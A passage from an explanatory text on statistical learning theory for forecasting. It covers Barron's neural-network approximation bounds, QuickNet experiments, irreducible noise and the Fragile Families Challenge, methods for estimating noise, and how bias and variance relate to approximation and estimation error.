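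Requiring C to be finite can also be demanding. Barron shows that C is finite if m has continuous derivatives up to order d/2 + 2 (rounded down), which means seven derivatives for ten predictors. Fixed basis functions also reach order 1/k when m has d/2 derivatives, so the favourable rate comes partly from restricting m. Fixed basis functions are still impractical for large d, since halving the range of each of ten predictors creates 1,024 cells.

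Even when C is moderate, the bound is a poor guide to how many units a network needs. For the bell-shaped function with ten predictors and r = 1, the bound is 40/k. Within that radius the function lies between 0.61 and 1, so a constant forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of at most 0.04. The bound falls below 0.04 only when the network has more than 1,000 units.

### What depth adds

Changing the inputs can reduce C. A function of the sum of squared predictors usually has a very large C, but Barron notes that if the analyst supplies the squares as extra inputs, the function depends only on one weighted sum of the inputs. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the squares in its first layer and the remaining one-variable function in its second.

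The same idea applies to any target built from simpler functions. Suppose eight predictors combine in pairs, the four results combine in pairs, and the last two results determine m. The target then consists of seven functions of two variables each. Approximating each of them with j basis functions gives a squared error of order j^(−s), by the formula for d = 2. If none of the seven functions is too steep, errors grow by at most a constant factor from one stage to the next. The total squared error is therefore of order k^(−s), where k = 7j is the total number of terms. A method that treats m as an arbitrary function of eight variables has a squared error of order k^(−s/4). With s = 2, reducing the squared error a hundredfold takes 10 times as many terms if the method uses the pairwise structure and 10,000 times as many if it does not.

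Depth can help even with a single predictor. Let t(x) rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and fall back to 0 on the second. Two hidden units of the form max(0, z) can compute it. Applying t ten times produces a sawtooth with 1,024 straight pieces, so a network with ten layers of two units each represents it exactly. In a network with one hidden layer, each such unit adds at most one bend, so the same sawtooth requires at least 1,023 units. Zhao attributes this kind of separation between deep and shallow networks to Matus Telgarsky. This result shows that a small deep network exists, but training may not find it. A forecaster can also seldom confirm that m has the structure that makes depth useful.

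### Balancing approximation against estimation

Every extra hidden unit brings d + 2 more parameters to estimate. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, combined the two costs. For a network with one hidden layer fitted to n independent observations, he showed that the excess risk is at most a constant times

C²/k + (kd/n) log n

The first term bounds the approximation error, and the second bounds the estimation error. Apart from the factor log n, the second term is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of observations, as in linear regression. The logarithm arises because the proof restricts the parameters to a fine grid and counts the candidate networks.

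Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

k = C√(n/(d log n))

At this k the two terms are equal, and their sum is 2C√(d log n/n). With C = 1, ten predictors and 10,000 observations, the formula gives about 10 hidden units, ignoring the constants.

| Hidden units | Approximation term | Estimation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 1.009 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.046 | 0.246 |
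| 10 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.192 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.184 | 0.234 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.461 | 0.481 |

The constants matter, since multiplying the approximation term by four would double the suggested number of units. But the sum is fairly flat near its minimum, so using half or twice the best number of units raises it by only about a quarter. Quadrupling the data to 40,000 observations raises the suggested number from 10 to 19.

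For fixed basis functions and a target with s derivatives, the corresponding sum is k^(−2s/d) + k/n. It is smallest when k is of order n^(d/(2s + d)), which gives an error of order

n^(−2s/(2s + d))

Barron notes that this is the minimax rate, so no method can guarantee a better rate for every target in the class. If the target has two derivatives, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one predictor and 11 times as much with ten. Under the network bound, halving the error from its level at 10,000 observations takes about 4.7 times as much data for any number of predictors, as long as C stays the same.

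### Choosing a class from data

Forecasters do not know C or s, and they cannot observe approximation error and estimation error separately. In practice, they compare function classes using learning curves, penalised criteria and validation on later data.

A learning curve plots the error on new cases against the number of training cases. In the earlier example of fitting a line or a quadratic to a curved relationship, the line's risk levels off at about 4.09 and the quadratic's at 4. A curve that is still falling indicates that estimation error is substantial and that more data should help. Once the curve is flat, the remaining error is noise and approximation error in unknown proportions. An analyst can't tell from the line's curve alone that 0.09 of its final level is approximation error, and can discover this only by trying a class whose curve levels off lower.

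Training error helps to estimate the curve's final level before the curve reaches it. For least squares with many more observations than coefficients, training error is about as far below that level as the error on new cases is above it. For the quadratic at 100 observations, the two errors average about 3.88 and 4.12, and their midpoint is 4. For very large models, researchers fit similar curves that depend on model size as well as the amount of data. With a time series, however, lengthening the training sample usually means adding older observations, so the curve may flatten or rise because the relationship has drifted.

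Penalised criteria add a penalty for complexity to the training error. For a model with p coefficients and noise variance σ², Akaike's information criterion amounts to adding about 2σ²p/n, and the Bayesian information criterion replaces the 2 with log n. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 4, each coefficient adds 0.08 under Akaike's criterion and 0.18 under the Bayesian one. These criteria need only one fit per model and no held-out data, but they depend on an estimate of the noise variance and do not detect drift. After regularisation or a search among predictors, they also need the effective degrees of freedom in place of p.

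Barron proved that choosing the number of hidden units from the data with a suitable penalty can achieve the balanced rate without knowledge of C. The proof requires a penalty multiplier above 5b²/3, where b is the width of the outcome's range, whereas a conventional choice is 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance. If b is 10 and σ² is 1, the proof requires a multiplier of at least 167 instead of 2, and a forecaster who used it would probably choose far too small a network.

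To validate models in time order, the analyst fits each one to, say, the first 200 months, forecasts a later month, adds one month to the training data and repeats. Every forecast uses only information from before the forecast date. Swanson and White, in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Linear Models*, compared networks with linear models for nine macroeconomic variables using out-of-sample criteria, including whether the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly. Unlike a penalty, validation in time order gives a worse score to a model whose relationships drift. It can also guide the choice of training window, which Moody's survey of neural networks for macroeconomic forecasting treats as a setting to select alongside the regularisation parameter.

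Its main weakness is the small number of test cases. Suppose an analyst had the best line and the true quadratic from the example, with no estimation error in either. Their squared errors differ by 0.089 on average, but the difference varies from case to case with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 720 test cases, or 60 years of monthly forecasts. The early forecasts also come from models fitted to less data than the final model will have, which favours simple classes. An analyst who tries many models and keeps the best one also needs a further test period, because the best score is partly luck.

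### QuickNet and its tests

Comparing networks of different sizes also requires fitting them, which is difficult. Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, describes a 1998 study of airline data in which the networks often failed to converge, and those that did converge did not find the best fit to the sample. Some that fitted the training data well performed poorly on held-out data.

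Barron's 1993 paper refines a lemma by Lee Jones to show that an analyst can add hidden units one at a time, without readjusting the internal weights of earlier units, and still achieve an error of order 1/k with k units. Finding each new unit is still a difficult nonlinear search, but a much smaller one than fitting all the units at once.

White's QuickNet replaces the search with random draws. Once a_j and b_j are known, a network is linear in the remaining coefficients. The procedure therefore

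1. draws a large number of hidden units at random and calculates the value of each for every past case;
2. adds these values to the original predictors to form a pool of candidates;
3. repeatedly adds the candidate most correlated with the current residuals, up to a preset maximum;
4. uses cross-validation to decide which of the added terms to keep.

However, a pool of candidate functions drawn without reference to m is a fixed basis, so Barron's lower bound applies. With M candidates, the approximation error for the least favourable target is at least of order M^(−2/d), no matter how well the selection works.

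Kock and Teräsvirta compared QuickNet with two other ways of selecting from the same pool. Autometrics starts from large models and removes terms through repeated significance tests. The marginal bridge estimator considers each candidate separately and uses a penalty to shrink the coefficients of weak ones to zero. Kock and Teräsvirta also changed the random draws, because White's original method often produced hidden units that barely varied over the sample.

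The first experiment used 500 simulated series of 600 observations from a known network with two hidden units, and the pool of more than 1,000 candidate terms included the true ones. The function class therefore contained the true regression function m, and the risk of the true model was the irreducible noise. For forecasts one step ahead, QuickNet's root mean squared error was 1.34 times that of the true model, compared with 1.46 for a linear autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own past values. In squared error, the excess risk was 80% of the noise for QuickNet and 112% for the autoregression. Since the class contained m, all of QuickNet's excess came from selecting and estimating the terms. On average it chose between nine and ten terms, but these included fewer than two of the six in the true model. Autometrics found between three and four of the six, and its excess risk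 was 22% of the noise.

The tests on real data used monthly consumer prices and unemployment in 11 countries, mostly from the 1960s to 2009. The pool contained 600 hidden units and six past values of the series. For most series, the tests included 240 forecasts at each horizon, each from a model trained on all earlier data. Ten-fold cross-validation determined the number of terms for QuickNet and the bridge estimator. A version of cross-validation designed for dependent data did not improve the results.

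For consumer prices one month ahead, QuickNet's error ratio relative to a linear autoregression averaged 16.8, because some models contained nearly identical terms with large coefficients of opposite sign and produced very inaccurate forecasts. Using the autoregression's forecast whenever QuickNet predicted a larger change than any in the training data reduced the ratio to 1.04.

The table gives the average error ratios for 12-month forecasts, with this correction applied. Each method used a separate model for the 12-month horizon, fitted either to changes in the series or to its level. The benchmark is a linear autoregression fitted to monthly changes and iterated forward. A ratio below 1 means a smaller error than the benchmark's.

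| Series | Linear | QuickNet | Bridge estimator | Autometrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, changes | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.837 |
| Prices, levels | 0.777 | 0.721 | 0.693 | 0.942 |
| Unemployment, changes | 1.031 | 1.109 | 1.047 | 1.215 |
| Unemployment, levels | 1.008 | 1.055 | 1.054 | 1.203 |

For prices, QuickNet beat the benchmark by at most 28%, but a linear model gained 27% when it was also fitted separately for the 12-month horizon, so most of QuickNet's gain came from fitting a separate model for that horizon. For unemployment, every flexible method was worse than the corresponding linear model. Results also varied by country. In models of the price level, QuickNet's 12-month ratio for the United States was 0.76, against 1.03 for the linear model, but for Italy the linear model was better, with a ratio of 0.72 against QuickNet's 0.81.

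Autometrics did worst in all four rows of the table, although it had done best in the simulation. Kock and Teräsvirta conclude that it excels when the pool contains a well-fitting model and does poorly otherwise. The bridge estimator applied to levels gave the most accurate 12-month price forecasts. Its models were almost linear, with all six past values and an average of 1.2 hidden units.

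## Irreducible noise: what it depends on and how it is estimated

Neither a larger sample nor a richer function class affects the irreducible noise, which is the average variance of the outcome among cases with the same predictors x:

R(m) = E[Var(y | x)]

A forecaster can lower irreducible noise only by changing the problem, for instance by adding a predictor, measuring an existing predictor more accurately or shortening the forecast horizon.

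### How the predictors determine the noise

Suppose that y = 2x + 3z + u, where x, z and u are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 4. For a forecaster who observes only x, the conditional mean is 2x, and 3z + u is noise with a variance of 9 + 4 = 13. If the forecaster also observes z, the conditional mean becomes 2x + 3z and the noise variance falls to 4. The process that generates y is the same in both cases, but observing z makes the 3z term predictable.

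An imprecise measurement of z removes only part of the noise that z contributes. If the forecaster observes z plus an independent error with variance v, the remaining variance of z is v/(1 + v), and the noise variance is 4 + 9v/(1 + v).

| What the forecaster observes | Irreducible noise |
|---|---|
| Neither x nor z | 17 |
| x | 13 |
| x, and z with error variance 1 | 8.5 |
| x, and z with error variance 0.25 | 5.8 |
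| x and z | 4 |

A new predictor also helps less when it is correlated with the existing ones. If x and z had a correlation of 0.8, the noise given x alone would be 9(1 − 0.64) + 4 = 7.24, so adding z would remove only 3.24.

In general,

E[Var(y | x)] = E[Var(y | x, z)] + E[Var(m(x, z) | x)]

where m(x, z) is the conditional mean given both predictors. The last term cannot be negative, so an extra predictor never raises the noise. It can still make the forecast worse, because the model has to estimate its effect. By the σ²p/n rule, a predictor that lowers the noise from 4.01 to 4 improves a linear regression only above about 400 observations.

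Irreducible noise depends on the forecast horizon because shocks accumulate. Suppose a series keeps 0.8 of its previous value each period and adds an independent shock with variance 1. The noise variance is 1 for a forecast one period ahead, 1.64 for two periods and 2.31 for four. At long horizons it approaches 2.78, the variance of the series.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In these examples the noise follows from a known formula, but with real data a forecaster sees only that the forecasts are inaccurate and has to work out why. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a large test of this kind. It used the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the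 child's life from birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for others. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions.

The organisers scored each submission by its R² on held-out families, where 0 means no better than forecasting the average of the training data and 1 means a perfect forecast. Salganik and colleagues report best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for the child's grade point average (GPA), 0.06 for grit, and between 0.03 and 0.05 for eviction, job training and layoff. A benchmark regression with four predictors did only slightly worse than the best submissions and beat many others. Its predictors were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

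The winning model for GPA leaves 81% of the variance unexplained. That 81% is the noise plus the model's excess risk, so, apart from sampling error in the score, it is an upper limit on the noise. The score alone does not show how far below this limit the noise lies.

The teams' forecasts were also much closer to each other than to the truth, even though they used a variety of methods. This could mean that the teams had all come close to the conditional mean, or that they shared the same estimation error, since they all learned from the same roughly 2,100 training cases. Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. This pattern would be expected if all the forecasts were close to the average, because every team would then make a large error on a child with unusually high or low grades.

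Garip (2020), in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, listed several possible explanations for the failure, including missing survey measures, too little data for machine learning and a limit on how predictable life outcomes are. Sara McLanahan, who co-wrote the study Garip discussed, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that it was too early to know whether luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories omit important variables. Luck and missing variables both count as noise relative to the survey's predictors, whereas a shortage of data causes estimation error.

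### Interviews with 40 families

To investigate the causes, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues carried out 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They chose many of the children because their GPA was far above or below the best algorithm's prediction, and excluded children in the training set. The lead interviewer for each family did not know the child's predicted or actual GPA.

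Lundberg and colleagues divide expected squared error into irreducible error, which is R(m), and learning error, which combines approximation and estimation error. The interviews pointed to three sources of irreducible error:

- **Events after the predictors were measured.** A girl they call Bella lost her father, and her mother became depressed. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give her predicted GPA as 3.06 and her actual GPA as 1.50. Another child, Charles, attended an online school from the basement for one term, where he often played video games. His GPA that term was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, and it later recovered.
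- **Circumstances the survey could have recorded but did not.** Lola had a neighbour who got her ready for school and grandparents who helped to house her. Her GPA was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04.
- **Imprecise answers.** Hennessey, asked how close she felt to her mother, chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. This put her in the same category as children with much milder difficulties. Her GPA was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

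Lundberg and colleagues base their argument about learning error on counts of variable combinations and model parameters. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed interactions only between pairs, a linear model would still have 500,500 parameters. Adding cases would reduce only the learning error, whereas adding variables would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error.

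The interviews show how children with the same survey answers can end up with different grades, but they can't show how much of the 81% is noise. Bella's GPA was 1.56 below the algorithm's prediction, but nobody knows the average GPA for children with her answers, so part of that gap could be learning error. Lundberg and colleagues therefore say only that events like those in the interviews may have caused the differences. They found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. They also expect that life outcomes in survey data will usually be hard to predict, but they call this speculation that needs testing. The likely exceptions are very short horizons and outcomes that a few variables, such as the outcome's own past value, predict well.

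### Whether anyone can know the limit

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to treating the division between reducible and irreducible error as fixed. They write f(a | b) for the forecast at predictors a from a model trained on outcomes b, and f* for the true function that links perfectly chosen and measured predictors to the outcome. The true outcome then equals the current forecast, f(x_observed | y_observed), plus four terms:

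- f*(x_true) − f(x_true | y_true), the error of a model trained on perfect data
- f(x_true | y_true) − f(x_true | y_observed), the effect of training on badly measured outcomes
- f(x_true | y_observed) − f(x_observed | y_observed), the effect of missing or badly measured predictors
- ε, the randomness that would remain even with perfect data and a perfect model

Only ε is irreducible in their sense. When the forecaster in the earlier example observes only x, the omitted 3z is part of R(m) but belongs to the third term. The second term matters for the Challenge because all six outcomes were self-reported. The squared errors from these terms do not simply add up, as the components of risk do, because the measurement errors and the model's error can be correlated.

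Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can know when the first three terms have reached zero. When a forecast stops improving, the remaining error may be only ε, or the model may lack a predictor that nobody has thought of or can yet measure. They therefore recommend making only tentative claims about how predictable an outcome is with current data and technology. They see early signs of high accuracy in work that uses administrative records and children's autobiographical essays. Lundberg and colleagues are more cautious about administrative records, which may offer more cases and variables but less useful ones.

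The two papers' positions are closer than their wording suggests. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a particular task and state that changing the task can reduce it. Yan and Rahal are right that a low score cannot prove an outcome unpredictable in principle. But their argument is equally compatible with a large ε, so it gives no reason to expect better data to make life outcomes predictable. The forecast horizon also limits accuracy. A forecast made when Bella was nine could account for her father's later death only to the extent that something observable at the time made his death more likely.

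A practical forecaster, such as a bank or a school, usually needs to know R(m) rather than ε. The forecaster has a particular set of predictors, and R(m) for that set is a definite number that data can help to estimate.

### Estimating the noise from data

The most direct way to estimate irreducible noise is to compare outcomes from cases with identical predictors. If two cases have the same x and their outcomes are independent given x, half the squared difference between the outcomes equals Var(y | x) on average. For example, outcomes of 3 and 5 give an estimate of 2. Averaging over many pairs makes the estimate precise. This method needs no assumption about the shape of m. However, the estimate will be too low if measurements from the same laboratory batch share part of their noise, and too high if the relationship between x and y has drifted between observations made decades apart.

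Cases with identical predictor values quickly become rare as the number of predictors grows. If the predictors are yes-or-no and all combinations are equally likely, a sample of 1,000 cases contains on average about 490 matching pairs with ten predictors, but fewer than one with 20.

The usual substitute is to compare cases with similar predictors. For two cases i and j, half the squared difference between their outcomes averages

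σ² + (m(x_i) − m(x_j))²/2

where σ² is the noise variance, assumed here to be the same for both. The second term is never negative, so differences in m make the estimate too high. Tong and Wang (2005), in *Estimating residual variance in nonparametric regression using least squares*, correct for this by regressing the squared differences on the squared distances between the predictors. The intercept estimates the noise at a distance of zero. This works if m is smooth and some pairs are close enough for the relationship to be nearly linear.

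*A nearest neighbor estimate of the residual variance* (Devroye, Györfi and colleagues, 2018) uses products of outcomes instead of differences. The method splits the sample in two and multiplies each outcome in one half by the outcome of its nearest neighbour in the other half. If the neighbour is close, the product averages about m(x)², because the noise in the two outcomes is independent. Subtracting the average product from the average of y² gives an estimate of R(m). A single neighbour's outcome is a poor forecast because it contains that neighbour's noise, but this noise averages out over many products.

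The random error of this estimate is of order 1/√n for any number of predictors d. Its bias is of order n^(−2/d) when m does not change too steeply and the predictors cover every part of their range densely enough. With more than four predictors, the bias can therefore exceed the random error, and Devroye and colleagues call this inevitable without stronger assumptions. Reducing the bias tenfold takes 10 times as much data with two predictors and 100,000 times as much with ten.

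Nearest neighbours are not close when there are many predictors. If 1,000 cases are spread evenly over a unit cube, a smaller cube that holds one case on average has sides of 0.001 with one predictor, 0.1 with three and 0.5 with ten. Real predictors are often strongly related, which brings neighbours closer. *Kernel Integrated R²* (2026) proves that the convergence rate of a nearest-neighbour estimate of a related measure of dependence depends on the intrinsic dimension of the predictors. If 50 predictors all vary along a three-dimensional surface, the relevant dimension d is 3. The paper also notes that the rate can be arbitrarily slow without regularity conditions.

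Devroye and colleagues also use their estimate to test whether dropping a predictor raises the noise. The forecaster estimates R(m) with and without the predictor, on separate samples, and keeps the predictor if the difference exceeds a threshold that shrinks as the samples grow. The forecaster can run this test before choosing any regression model.

Another approach is to extrapolate a learning curve. The forecaster fits a formula such as

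R(n) = R∞ + a·n^(−b)

to a model's risk at several sample sizes and takes R∞ as the noise. This requires the curve to keep the same form beyond the data, and the approximation error to vanish as n grows.

The extrapolation can be very sensitive to small changes in the measured risk. Suppose the risk is 5.00 with 100 cases, 4.70 with 200 and 4.50 with 400. The second doubling reduces the risk by two-thirds as much as the first, and if that ratio continues, the risk approaches a limit of 4.10. If the last figure were 4.52, the limit would be 4.25, and if it were 4.48, the limit would be 3.88. The problem is worse with many predictors because the curve is flatter. At the minimax rate for a target with two derivatives, doubling the sample removes 43% of the excess risk with one predictor but only 11% with 20, so the curve can look almost flat while the risk is still far above the noise. Estimates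 of the entropy of text from the error curves of language models depend on the same kind of extrapolation. For stock returns, researchers have instead derived a "limits-to-learning" bound on how much predictability a model must miss because its data are limited.

### Why residuals confuse misfit with noise

Forecasters often skip these methods and estimate the noise from the model's residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values. On new cases, the average squared residual measures the model's risk, which includes the model's own error as well as the noise. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x² + ε, suppose the noise variance were 0.01 instead of 4. With a large sample, the line's residual variance would approach 0.01 + 0.089 = 0.099, almost ten times the noise variance. Training residuals can also be too small, because a flexible model can fit part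 of the noise.

The same confusion affects methods meant to separate noise from lack of knowledge. Machine-learning researchers call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the uncertainty about the true relationship epistemic uncertainty. A popular method, the deep ensemble, trains several neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The method estimates aleatoric uncertainty by the average of the predicted variances and epistemic uncertainty by the spread of the predicted means.

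Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this and similar methods omit two parts of epistemic uncertainty, approximation error and estimation bias. Estimation bias is the systematic gap between the average fitted model and the best-in-class function. Regularisation and limited data can cause it even when the class contains the true function. If all the networks make the same mistake, their means agree and the epistemic estimate stays low. But the mistake enlarges their residuals, so they learn to predict a larger variance.

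In their main illustration, which has one predictor, the true function oscillates rapidly with almost no noise at low values of x, then becomes simple with large noise at high values. The regularised networks failed to recover the oscillations. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty in that region was substantial and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was small, although nearly all of its error there was reducible. A forecaster who trusted these estimates would see no point in improving the model at low x, where improvement would help most.

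Jiménez and colleagues also compared the spread of a ten-network ensemble with the variation among networks trained on 20 different samples, with ten random starts per sample. The ensemble's spread was smaller than this variation because all its members were trained on the same sample. The spread was also too small when ensembles were trained on random resamples of the data. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

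The paper plays down approximation error, on the grounds that it vanishes for universal approximators such as many deep networks. But a network of fixed size can still have approximation error, which inflates the noise estimate in the same way as estimation bias does.

Repeated outcomes at the same x can separate noise from a model's excess risk. If pairs of such cases give a noise variance of 0.01 and a fitted line's residual variance on new cases is 0.099, the remaining 0.089 is the line's excess risk. Without repeats or close neighbours, a forecaster can still test richer or better-regularised models on held-out data. Each reliable improvement lowers the upper limit on the noise variance, but repeated failures to improve do not establish that the limit equals the noise variance.

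## Why bias is not approximation error and variance is not estimation error

The risk above the irreducible noise splits either into approximation error and estimation error or into squared bias and variance. The two pairs match, or very nearly match, for linear least squares. For trees, neural networks and other flexible models, they can differ so much that a procedure with no bias may still use a function class that cannot express m.

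### Brown and Ali's theorem

The split into approximation and estimation error goes through f_H, the best function in the class, and the split into bias and variance goes through f̄, the average of the fitted models. Brown and Ali relate the two splits by comparing the risks of f_H and f̄. Write f̂ for the model that training returns and ĝ for the best fit to the same sample, which differs from f̂ if training stops short. They define

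- estimation bias = R(f̄) − R(f_H)
- estimation variance = E[R(ĝ)] − R(f̄)

The two add up to the expected estimation error, because R(f̄) cancels. The theorem states that

squared bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = optimisation error + estimation variance

Under squared error the proof is short. The excess risk of any fixed rule is its mean squared distance from m, and f̄ is a fixed rule, so

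E[(m(x) − f̄(x))²] = R(f̄) − R(m) = [R(f_H) − R(m)] + [R(f̄) − R(f_H)]

This is the first line of the theorem. For the second, recall that expected risk is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Noise and squared bias together equal R(f̄), which leaves

variance = E[R(f̂)] − R(f̄) = E[R(f̂) − R(ĝ)] + (E[R(ĝ)] − R(f̄))

Estimation error therefore contributes to both bias and variance. In the earlier ridge example, all of the squared bias of 0.049 was estimation bias. An analyst who mistook it for approximation error might add predictors or interactions, which would not help, instead of collecting a larger sample, which would.

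When training finds the best fit, all the variance is estimation variance. This includes the peak in variance that causes double descent, in which risk rises and then falls again as a model grows.

### Linear least squares

The two splits give the same numbers whenever f̄ equals f_H, because the estimation bias is then zero. Least squares meets this condition if m is a linear function of the predictors, since the estimated coefficients then equal the true ones on average.

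Brown and Ali argue that the match holds for least squares in general because the method is unbiased. This is only approximately true if m is not linear and the inputs vary from sample to sample. For the straight line fitted to y = x² + ε, the average fitted intercept is about 0.27/n below the best one. With 20 observations, the squared bias exceeds the approximation error of 0.089 by about 0.0002, which is too small to notice in a forecast.

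Brown and Ali point out that a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, already divides the bias of a linear model into two such parts. Neither part can be negative in a linear model, but the theorem holds for any function class, and in many classes the estimation bias can be negative.

### Averages that leave the function class

No member of H has a lower risk than f_H. The estimation bias can therefore be negative only if f̄ lies outside H, which happens easily with trees. A regression stump is a tree with a single split, so it forecasts one constant below the split and another above it. Brown and Ali draw two stumps:

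| | Below the split | Split | Above the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump 1 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Stump 2 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 9.8 |

Their average is 6.55 for x below 1.6, 8.0 between 1.6 and 2.1, and 9.4 above 2.1. This average has three levels, so no single stump can reproduce it, and it can follow a rising curve more closely than any stump.

In a simple example, the squared bias is a third smaller than the approximation error. Let m(x) = x, with x uniform between 0 and 1. The best stump splits at 1/2 and forecasts 1/4 and 3/4, which gives an approximation error of 1/48, or 0.021. Suppose that half of all samples lead to a split at 1/3 and half to a split at 2/3, and that each stump forecasts the correct average on either side of its split. Every fitted stump then has an excess risk of 1/36, or 0.028. The average of the two stumps forecasts 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 on successive thirds of the range.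 Its excess risk is the squared bias, which is 1/72, or 0.014, so the estimation bias is −0.007.

Since the expected estimation error cannot be negative, a negative estimation bias requires an estimation variance of at least the same magnitude. Here the estimation variance is 0.014, twice the magnitude of the estimation bias. Neal argues that textbooks should stop presenting the trade-off between bias and variance as universal, and he has good evidence for neural networks of increasing width. But Brown and Ali are right that a trade-off is unavoidable in this case, because the variance of the individual fits at least offsets whatever f̄ gains by lying outside the class.

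Brown and Ali also ran simulations with 1,000 samples of 100 observations each, drawn from y = x + 5 sin(2x) + ε, where x lies between 0 and 15 and the noise ε has a standard deviation of 3. As they made regression trees deeper, the squared bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six, while their measure of approximation error stayed positive. Nearest-neighbour regression, which forecasts the average outcome of the k closest cases, behaved similarly as k decreased. They conclude that bias is a flawed measure of what a model family can express.

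The conclusion is sound, but the experiments probably exaggerate it. Brown and Ali used the best of the 1,000 trained models as f_H, but the true f_H is at least as good. A tree of depth six can divide the range into 64 equal intervals. With the right constant on each, its approximation error is about 0.23, compared with a noise variance of 9, and each further level cuts the approximation error by roughly three quarters. For deep trees, much of the measured approximation error must therefore be estimation error that remained in even the best of the 1,000 models.

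Some researchers define approximation error relative to the particular tree instead of the class. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, study forests that estimate how the effect of a treatment varies between people. In their simplest example, the effect is θ for people with a certain feature and −θ for everyone else, and a tree with one split has to find that feature among irrelevant ones. If θ is 1 and the tree succeeds in 80% of samples, its estimate for a person with the feature is 1 in those samples and 0 in the others, ignoring noise within the leaves. The squared bias is then 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. Hou and Fernández-Loría count the whole 0.20 as approximation error, because a tree with the wrong split cannot express the effect. Measured against f_H, all of it is estimation error, because the class contains a tree with the right split, which the method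 would find with enough data.

### A class with two members

The two splits can divide the same error in completely different ways. Let H contain only the constants +1 and −1, and let the outcome be symmetric noise around zero, so m = 0. The procedure chooses +1 if the sample average is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Each constant has an excess risk of 1, and both are best in class, so the approximation error is 1 and the estimation error is zero in every sample. But the procedure chooses each constant half the time, so f̄ = 0, which equals m. The squared bias is therefore zero and the variance is 1. In Brown and Ali's terms, an estimation bias of −1 cancels the approximation error, and an estimation variance of 1 brings the expected excess risk back to 1.

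The variance stays at 1 however large the sample is, because the sample average is always as likely to be positive as negative. An analyst who thought of variance as the error due to limited data would collect more data without reducing it. The problem is better described as approximation error, because the class is too small.

Averaging also reduces the error, since the average of many fits need not belong to H. With B independent samples, the average forecast has an expected excess risk of 1/B. In practice an analyst has one sample and averages over random resamples of it, which helps less. In a large sample, the share of resamples that favour +1 is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, so the averaged forecast is roughly uniform between −1 and +1 and its mean squared error is about 1/3. Resampling therefore removes about two thirds of the error, all of which the bias–variance decomposition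 counts as variance and the approximation–estimation decomposition counts as approximation error.

### The missing cross term

The two-constant class also exposes a common mistake in geometry. Write ‖g‖² for the average of g(x)² over the population, and ⟨g, h⟩ for the average of g(x)h(x). Since excess risk is a squared distance from m, it is tempting to go from m to f_H and from there to f̂, and add up the squared distances:

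‖m − f_H‖² + ‖f_H − f̂‖²

Take f_H to be +1. The first term is 1. The second is 0 when the procedure chooses +1 and 4 when it chooses −1, or 2 on average. The sum is 3, although the excess risk is always 1. The correct expansion has a third term:

‖f̂ − m‖² = ‖f_H − m‖² + ‖f̂ − f_H‖² + 2⟨f̂ − f_H, f_H − m⟩

The cross term is 0 when f̂ is +1 and −4 when f̂ is −1. Its average of −2 brings the total back to 1. The estimation error is the squared distance ‖f̂ − f_H‖² plus the cross term. At least one published decomposition for multi-step forecasts omits the cross term.

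Whether this matters depends on the shape of H. Start at f_H and move a fraction t of the way to f̂. The excess risk at that point is

‖f_H − m‖² + 2t⟨f̂ − f_H, f_H − m⟩ + t²‖f̂ − f_H‖²

For small t, the term in t outweighs the term in t². If the inner product were negative, a small step towards f̂ would lower the risk, and if it were positive, a small step in the opposite direction would lower it. Neither is possible if H contains the function at the end of the step, because f_H has the lowest risk in H.

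- A linear class, such as all straight lines, contains the steps in both directions. The inner product is zero, and the squared distances add up as in Pythagoras' theorem.
- A convex class contains every weighted average of its members, so it includes the steps towards f̂ but perhaps not those away from it. The inner product is never negative. If H is the interval of constants from −1 to 1 and m = 2, then f_H = 1, and a fitted value of 0.5 gives 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25.
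- In other classes it can have either sign. With the two constants and m = 0 it is zero or negative, but if m = 2 and f̂ is −1, the cross term is +4.

In a convex class, the estimation error is therefore at least ‖f̂ − f_H‖², so a model whose risk is close to the lowest in H makes forecasts close to those of f_H. Convexity also keeps f̄ inside H, which rules out a negative estimation bias under squared error. Ridge regression with a fixed limit on its coefficients uses a convex class. Neural networks with k hidden units do not form a convex class, because the average of two such networks generally needs 2k units, and neither do trees with a fixed number of leaves.

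### Convexity and sample size

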